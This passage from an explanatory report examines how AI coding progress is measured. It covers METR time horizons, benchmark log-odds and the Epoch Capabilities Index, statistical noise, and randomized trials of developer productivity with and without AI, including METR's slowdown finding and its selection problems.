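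Errors in human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the trend. If every baseliner took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with several assumptions about the human data. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they should and also change the slope of the line.

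### Dependence on the mix of tasks

ErnestScribbler's doubling times were stable partly because the tasks stayed the same. When METR replaced or revised many of them for Time Horizon 1.1, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper and reduced the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the change worthwhile because the collection is better overall. That is reasonable, but part of the apparent acceleration came from choosing different tasks.

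A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the collection is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, which would have been one explanation for the difference. Almost all of the difference came from a few long machine-learning research tasks that ask for an optimised result, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually strong. The model would have ranked lower on a collection with fewer of these tasks, and no rule determines how many to include.

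Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling of time adds the same amount, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the low end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth over the next two years took less improvement in capability than the chart suggests. The newest models have horizons well above that range.

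METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software and related fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. "The time horizon of AI" is therefore shorthand for the horizon on one collection of tasks.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them, whereas each step of a long task depends on earlier steps.

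The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that the model completes with very different reliability. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks the model does reliably can get more from it than a 50% success rate suggests.

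Finally, the horizon doesn't measure how much time a developer saves. Suppose a task is at an agent's four-hour horizon, so the agent succeeds half the time, and asking and reviewing take 25 minutes, as in the first section's example. A newcomer who would need four hours by hand saves about an hour and a half on average, while a maintainer who could do the task in 40 minutes loses five minutes.

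## Comparing trend lines across benchmarks

Most claims that progress in AI coding is accelerating or stalling rest on benchmark percentages rather than METR's measure of task length in hours. Whether a trend in percentages appears to speed up or slow down depends on the scale. Suppose one model raises the best score on a benchmark from 50% to 60%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large in percentage points, but it removes only a fifth of the remaining failures, while the second removes half.

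Log-odds take both successes and failures into account. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, the log-odds are

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds. Going from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19, a gain of 0.75, so the later model improved more on this scale.

Now imagine a benchmark on which the best model gains exactly 1 unit of log-odds every six months.

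| Months | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | |
| 6 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 12 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 18 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 24 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 30 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 36 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

The odds multiply by about 2.7 every six months, so they form an exponential curve when plotted directly and a straight line when plotted as log-odds. When plotted as percentages, the same progress would seem to be speeding up after one year and slowing down after three.

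Log-odds can mislead too, because they assume that a perfect score is possible. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, so according to Understanding AI a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of 0.37 in log-odds. If the real maximum is 93.5%, the two models got 92.4% and 96.5% of that maximum, and the gain in log-odds is 0.81. Nobody knows the maximum for SWE-bench Verified, because models have passed some of its faulty tasks.

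### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks

A benchmark is informative for only part of the climb from 0% to 100%, so a long trend line needs several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined nearly 40 at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

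expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵦ (*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A took only the easier benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability is 0. Model B took both and scored 88% and 27%. Those scores put it 2 units above the easier benchmark and 1 unit below the harder one, so its ability is 2 and the harder benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, which is 1 unit above it, so its ability is 4. Models A and C are therefore 4 units apart, a comparison that is possible only because model B took both benchmarks.

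With real data the slopes are unknown as well, and no set of values fits every score exactly. A program therefore finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses a Bayesian model to give a range of plausible values for each. Because all the values are fitted together, a new benchmark result can slightly change the ECI of models that nobody has retested.

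The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. Only differences between scores are meant to be compared, and Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fit that rule fairly well, since they are 5 points apart and their horizons differ by a little more than one doubling.

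Combining benchmarks reduces saturation but doesn't remove it. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In a simplified model, a score of 50% on that tier determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The slope of the curve relating score to ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same uncertainty in the score causes about five times as much uncertainty in ability at 95% as at 50%.

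The general index can also be a poor guide to coding. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes a software-engineering version, which keeps the difficulties and slopes but recalculates each model's ability from coding benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have scored higher on this version than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics version. A company that chose a coding agent by the general index would tend to underrate Claude.

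### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether a single straight line still describes progress since 2023 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so they compared the curves on how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. They also tried several ways of choosing which AI models to include, partly because a burst of releases can look like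 faster progress.

On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether the rate of progress rose once and then stayed constant or is still rising. Forecasts for 2028 would differ enormously between these two cases.

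WeirdML was the only benchmark where a single straight line predicted best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a real change of pace.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. "Reasoning" is a loose label, because companies began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

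The estimated speedup depends on the method. Epoch AI's September 2026 update found that the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also covered older models and divided them by date instead of type. It found that the ECI record grew 90% faster from April 2024, a ratio of 1.9, but that METR's time horizon grew only 40% faster from October 2024.

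### The Mythos Preview breakpoint

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It began using the index to look for accelerations with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its researchers choose a breakpoint, fit one line to the company's best models before it and another to those after it, and divide the second slope by the first.

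| Where the line is broken | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks hardly affects the first slope but more than doubles the second. With the later break, the second line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a small error in either score changes the slope a lot. If Mythos Preview's score were 2 points too high, a slope measured over two months would be too steep by 12 points a year, while one measured over two years would be too steep by only 1. An error of that size is quite possible because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left its score very uncertain. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks an even greater source of uncertainty.

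Later results make a lasting fourfold acceleration unlikely. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. In Epoch's public series, which covers all companies but not Mythos Preview, the record rose by 3.9 points between early March and early June 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the usual rate for reasoning models. Mythos Preview may still have been an unusually large step for Anthropic. The company attributes it to human research and not to help from AI, but the cause can't be determined from the slope.

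### Order without distance

All these calculations assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. Scores can rank models but not measure how far apart they are. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first 50% better.

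Suppose four successive models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which turns steady progress into an acceleration, while taking square roots turns it into a slowdown. All three versions put the models in the same order, so we need some other reason to prefer one before we can say whether progress is accelerating.

The S-shaped curve that links ability to score determines the distances in the ECI. Epoch assumed that curve by convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same with either curve.

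The larger worry is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many new ones appeared from 2024 on, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models that were good at those tasks. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the newer benchmarks exaggerate the differences between reasoning models, the index could bend upwards in 2024 even though progress was steady.

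METR's chart may have a similar flaw. It combines a set of very short tasks with a set of much longer ones, and the line steepens at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. If the chart does have this flaw, the time horizon and the ECI would not be independent evidence of an acceleration in 2024.

Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if newer benchmarks do separate models more sharply and Epoch's method corrects for it properly. Results on WeirdML don't settle the question either, because both explanations predict a straight line there. Lewis's explanation predicts one because a single benchmark has no join between old and new tests, and Epoch's does because companies didn't train for WeirdML's conditions.

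Epoch's method can handle changing benchmarks by separating a model's ability from a benchmark's slope, as long as every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis accepts the mathematics but doubts that assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defends the single scale by noting that its results agree with expert assessments of models. The agreement is incomplete. The scale made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. Limited data on the older models may explain the difference.

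A better defence of fitting a straight line to past ECI values is that it may predict future ones. If the line reliably predicts the next six months of values, it is useful for planning whether or not each point represents the same amount of capability. Lewis's argument is compatible with such forecasts, but it counts against concluding from them that AI is becoming more capable at a constant rate.

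Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero and exist independently of AI, but Lewis argues that capability still need not be proportional to them. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, the increase from 4.5 to 4.6 was larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, one step among many. Lewis suspects that the curve is exponential partly because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder.

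The argument is convincing against statements such as "AI became twice as capable", but it doesn't affect many practical questions. A manager who wants to know whether an agent can take on week-long jobs needs the horizon in hours, not a general scale of capability. Lewis himself thinks economic measures are the least bad summary because they are closest to what people care about.

Even the order of models can depend on the mix of tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds human test-takers and splits the index into several abilities. By mid-2026, the best models roughly matched skilled generalists on agentic tasks, but human experts still led in fluid intelligence, so a single ranking of people and models could not show both results.

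### Noise in the points

A trend line is also only as good as its points. If a benchmark's *n* tasks are a random sample of the work of interest, a score *p* has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. With 100 tasks, it extends about 8 points either way.

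Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the gap between their scores. Suppose that, on a 500-task benchmark, the first model solves 25 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 15 that the first fails. The first leads by 2 percentage points. If each of those 40 tasks were equally likely to go to either model, one model would still lead by at least that much about 15% of the time.

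In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Luu found that a small group of tasks determines the ranking of the best models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with about 100 tasks. These models solve most of the tasks either nearly every time or almost never. Replacing a few of the tasks that determine the ranking could move Claude Opus 4.8 from well behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it.

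Luu also ran agents repeatedly on three small tasks. In two, the agents had to make code faster, and in the third they had to write a program that plays the game Lost Cities. On one of the speed tasks, the average result for different GPT models and settings ranged from 0.986 to 1.055 times the original speed. Results for GPT-5.5 at a single setting had a standard deviation of 0.075 between runs, which is larger than the 0.069 gap between the highest and lowest averages. If every setting varied as much, a single run of the worst would beat a single run of the best about a quarter of the time, and the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about ten runs of each.

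Costs were just as noisy. Luu tested an add-on that makes the agent write tersely to save money. After two runs it appeared to cut the cost per run by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45, but after 50 runs the saving was 26%.

More runs don't help when models rank differently on different tasks. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the same speed task, and at lower cost, but clearly worse on the game. Higher effort settings, which let a model think longer, made GPT-5.6 Luna steadily worse at the speed task and better at the game. Luu spent about 15 seconds writing each task and advises against reading much into the results. The results are poor evidence about which model is best, but they show how easily a few trials can support opposite conclusions.

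Changes in the harness or in spending can look like progress in the models. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5's score rose from 23.3% to 41.8%, a gain of 0.86 in log-odds, largely because of looser limits. Most trend lines mix results from basic agents with results from agents that have carefully tuned tools and prompts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecast the two separately in early 2025.

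Expensive versions also tend to set the records. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records were OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computing power per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5 released on the same day, or about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The trend line ran about halfway between the two, so a team using the ordinary version was a little over a month behind the trend.

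### Checks for a coding trend line

- Replot percentages as log-odds, and be wary of scores below about 5% or above 95%.
- Move any breakpoint by one model in each direction and see how much the growth rate changes.
- Find out whether the tasks, harness, effort setting and spending limit stayed the same along the line.
- Count the tasks and the runs. A 2-point lead on 500 tasks may be luck.
- Look for the same bend in work that programs can't grade. In METR's study, acceptance by maintainers appeared to rise more slowly than pass rates, though the evidence was weak.
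- Keep to the chart's own units, so that a doubled time horizon isn't reported as doubled capability or doubled productivity.

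## Randomized trials of working with and without AI

Benchmark scores and time horizons don't measure the developer's own time. To measure it, researchers have to compare work done with AI to work done without it. If developers choose whether to use AI, those who use it may finish sooner for other reasons. They may be more skilled or more motivated than those who avoid it, and they may save it for the tasks it suits.

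In a randomized trial, a researcher randomly assigns each developer to work with or without access to AI. The two groups then differ in skill, motivation and workload only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance alone is likely to produce. A larger difference is good evidence that access to AI changed the results.

Researchers can also randomize by task. Every developer then does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers mostly cancel out. This matters a lot in small trials. Suppose 16 developers take part, and someone one standard deviation slower than average takes 1.65 times as long over a typical task. If the researchers instead split the developers randomly into two groups of eight, then about a third of the time one group will take at least 28% longer than the other, even without AI.

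Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI measures AI's effect on one task at a time, so it misses any gain from taking on different work or running several tasks at once. Randomly assigning developers or whole teams can capture those gains, but it takes far more people.

### One set task

The best-known early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), gave all participants the same task. Researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a text request for a page and returned the page or the right error code. They randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as they typed. They timed each programmer until the code passed twelve tests, which the participants could see. Pay ranged from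 $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

The Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the group without it averaged 161. The Copilot group therefore took 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%), making it about 2.3 times as fast.

These averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group (78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the other). Because some people dropped out, chance alone no longer determined who was in each average. If the slowest gave up, the true effect was probably larger, since more people dropped out of the group without Copilot, but nobody knows why they left. The choice of task is a bigger problem. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unrepresentative of most software development and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. Participants also had no existing code to understand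 and no reviewer to satisfy.

Later trials with set tasks mostly found smaller savings. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. At Google, 96 engineers did a realistic C++ task, and those with AI were 21% faster on average, although the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved algorithmic Python problems 42.3% faster with Copilot. Less experienced programmers gained more in the freelancer and ANZ trials, but senior engineers gained more at Google.

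Some newer experiments have very small comparison groups. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people worked with AI and 14 without, under a 25-minute limit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every subtask, but a rate near 50% in a group of 14 has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

### Months of access at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials that three companies ran to decide whether, or how widely, to adopt Copilot. Developers did their normal jobs, and the researchers counted their pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program). The table gives the estimated effect of using Copilot, with standard errors in brackets.

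| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| What chance decided | Access, by person or team | Access, by person | Start date, by team |
| Pull requests | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |
| Commits | +18% (11) | −4% (22) | no data |
| Builds | +23% (14) | +92% (27) | no data |

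After exclusions, the combined sample was 4,867 developers, and their pull requests rose by 26% with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues weight each company by the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft gets 64% of the weight and the electronics maker, despite its 3,054 developers, gets only 6%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, reports the same 26% increase and warns that results vary across the experiments.

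Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Because developers chose whether to sign up, comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the selection bias that randomization is meant to remove. Cui and colleagues compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, then divide the difference by the offer's effect on adoption. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% and average adoption by about 18 percentage points, so the estimated effect on users is 3.9/0.18, or about 22%. The division also increases the error from 3.8 points to 22. The 27% in the table comes from a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups' adoption differed most.

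Developers can open more pull requests by making each one smaller. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. This is plausible for a tool that completes lines, but less so for an agent. Their evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they looked at. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, so part of the 92% rise in builds may have been trial and error.

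A second trial at Accenture failed when layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined effect on pull requests to 21%. The Microsoft trial ended early because developers in the control group heard about AI coding tools and asked for them.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues wanted to time real tasks whose definitions were fixed in advance. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, mostly of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

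Developers were randomly assigned to work with AI allowed on 136 tasks and prohibited on 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their active working time, including corrections after review but not time spent waiting for a reviewer. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but by bad luck the AI tasks were also harder. Developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

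log *T* = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*.

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affects the time. The fitted value of *β* is about 0.174, and exp(0.174) is 1.19, so AI access made a task of a given difficulty take 19% longer. The uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84.

On average, both the outside experts and the developers had expected AI to save time. A negative number in the table means tasks take less time with AI.

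| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The interval ranges from almost no slowdown to a severe one, but it excludes the 20% time saving that the developers believed they had made. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 119.

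The developers had a fair idea of which tasks suited AI, though they were too optimistic about all of them. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In the web-server trial, participants estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured gain. Programmers who had just used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it, so an hour or more of use seems to have taught the Copilot users little about their own speed. Knowing that such estimates can be wrong may make people more cautious. In a survey by METR (2026) of how much AI raised the value of people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

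### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. By contrast, a developer new to Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain steps of saving or sharing code, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. The projects were also large and old. Developers found that AI did worse in such code and sometimes edited unrelated files. Much of the information AI needed was unwritten, such as which odd-looking line kept an old data format working.

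Unreliable output also took up developers' time. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One "wasted at least an hour" on an attempt with AI, then discarded it and did the task by hand. In the screen recordings, when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

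The fifth explanation is over-optimism. The other four depend on it, because developers who knew that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. These developers kept using it because they thought it was helping. Some may also have preferred working with AI, since several found it less effortful and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

Critics argued that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor properly. Only 44% had used it before, and the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. But developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as newcomers, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the result. One fast developer is weak evidence, especially as heavy users may also get slower at working without AI. A related complaint is that timing separate tasks discourages people from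 writing instructions for an agent that would save time only over months, and the trial can't rule this out.

Critics also objected to hourly pay because it rewards slow work. But that incentive is the same with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if AI made it easier to dawdle. The measurements hold up well. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported. Some tasks were never reviewed, but the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about how long their corrections would have taken.

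Two participants later wrote about the trial and drew different lessons. One, who maintained a project of about a million lines of code, accepted that AI had slowed the work while making repetitive tasks more fun, and doubted that more practice would have changed much. The other found the slowdown plausible for early 2025 but thought the models had improved so much within months that the result would soon be misleading. This developer had also kept daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI.

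### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
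| Returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number again means less time, so both groups were faster with AI, though both intervals include zero. Some summaries have reported the result as a slowdown, probably because METR worded it as a "speedup of -18%". *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts that present the number as proof of an 18% productivity boost, since METR itself calls the data unreliable.

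The main problem is a selection effect, which distorts results when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

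Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, a perfectly run trial of the remaining six will measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This distorts the comparison more than withholding tasks before assignment, because the finished tasks with and without AI are then no longer alike. If developers abandoned the hardest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

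Timing also became unreliable. A developer might run agents on two tasks at once, give each 20 minutes of attention and finish both within an hour. Timing each task from start to finish would give a total of almost two hours, while counting only the developer's attention would give 40 minutes. Participants who worked like this told METR they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. Developers expected large savings on the withheld tasks, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be far too high. But AI did better in that trial on the tasks where developers expected the most from it, so including the withheld tasks would probably have raised the estimate by some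 unknown amount.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to gauge that amount from METR's published data. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the developer who gained most was 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't offer the result as a correction. The result suggests that moderate selection could hide a useful gain, but it can't rule out a much larger gain, because the missing tasks may be unlike anything in the data.

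### What each design gives up

| What chance assigns | Example | Main strength | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on one set task | Peng and colleagues | Everyone does the same work | The task may suit AI unusually well |
| AI on each task a developer chooses | METR's two trials | Real work, with each developer as their own comparison | Developers hold back tasks they want AI for |
| AI for a person or team over months | Cui and colleagues | Can include changes in how people work | Low precision, and a control group that wants access |

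METR is considering a return to set tasks, so that developers can't withhold any. But the developers would then be working on code they hadn't written. Newcomers to a project, like METR's contractors, are far slower than its maintainers, so AI could save them much more time. The results would therefore be weak evidence of how AI affects experts working on their own projects.

Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But some would have to give up AI completely, and the keenest users would be the most likely to refuse. An employer can restrict access without asking for volunteers, but Microsoft couldn't keep such a restriction in place for eight months in 2022 and 2023, when the tools were far weaker.

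The estimates are also less precise. The confidence interval in Cui and colleagues' study of 4,867 developers is about 40 percentage points wide, while METR's first trial had a 37-point interval with 16 developers. The two trials measured different things, but the larger trial's lack of precision comes mostly from its design. At Microsoft, 63% of developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) contained no pull request, and many people with access to Copilot didn't use it.

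METR also suggests shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI for a few days. Trials that compare AI models avoid the refusals because everyone keeps some form of AI, but they can't measure the benefit of working with AI over working without it.

The outcomes are as hard to compare as the designs. The main trials measured minutes to pass twelve tests, pull requests per week and hours per chosen task. These measures can't be converted into one another, so averaging the 56%, 26% and −19% into one "effect of AI" would be meaningless. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on AI assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and concluded that its central problem is a lack of comparability rather than a lack of studies.

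### A trial of code upkeep

All of these trials measure time or output only until the code is finished or merged. If AI produces code that is harder to change, another developer will have to do extra work later, which these trials don't measure. Borg and colleagues ran an experiment to test this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and published it in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026.

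In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned each of a new group of developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. They timed this work and scored the code with CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 that falls when an analysis tool detects patterns known to make code hard to understand.

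Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second developer took or to the quality of the result. Borg and colleagues estimate that any benefit was small at most, and they found no consistent sign of harm. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI, but they treat that figure as observational, so differences between the developers who used AI and those who didn't could have affected both their speed and the code they passed on.

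The experiment's reassuring results apply to the AI assistants of its time and to a small application that one new developer changes once. It took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, so participants wrote or at least saw most of the code as it was added. An agent can add thousands of lines that nobody has read, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agent code can affect later maintenance. Borg and colleagues name bloated code and developers' weaker grasp of their own programs as the risks to study next. Testing either would require following a project for months with some developers working without agents, and METR has already struggled to find people willing to work without them for a few hours.

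## Studies that change the model and keep the developers

A trial that compares AI with no AI can show whether developers gain from the tool they used, but not what they would gain from a model that scores 10 points higher on a benchmark. To find that out, researchers have to change the model while keeping the developers and the work the same.

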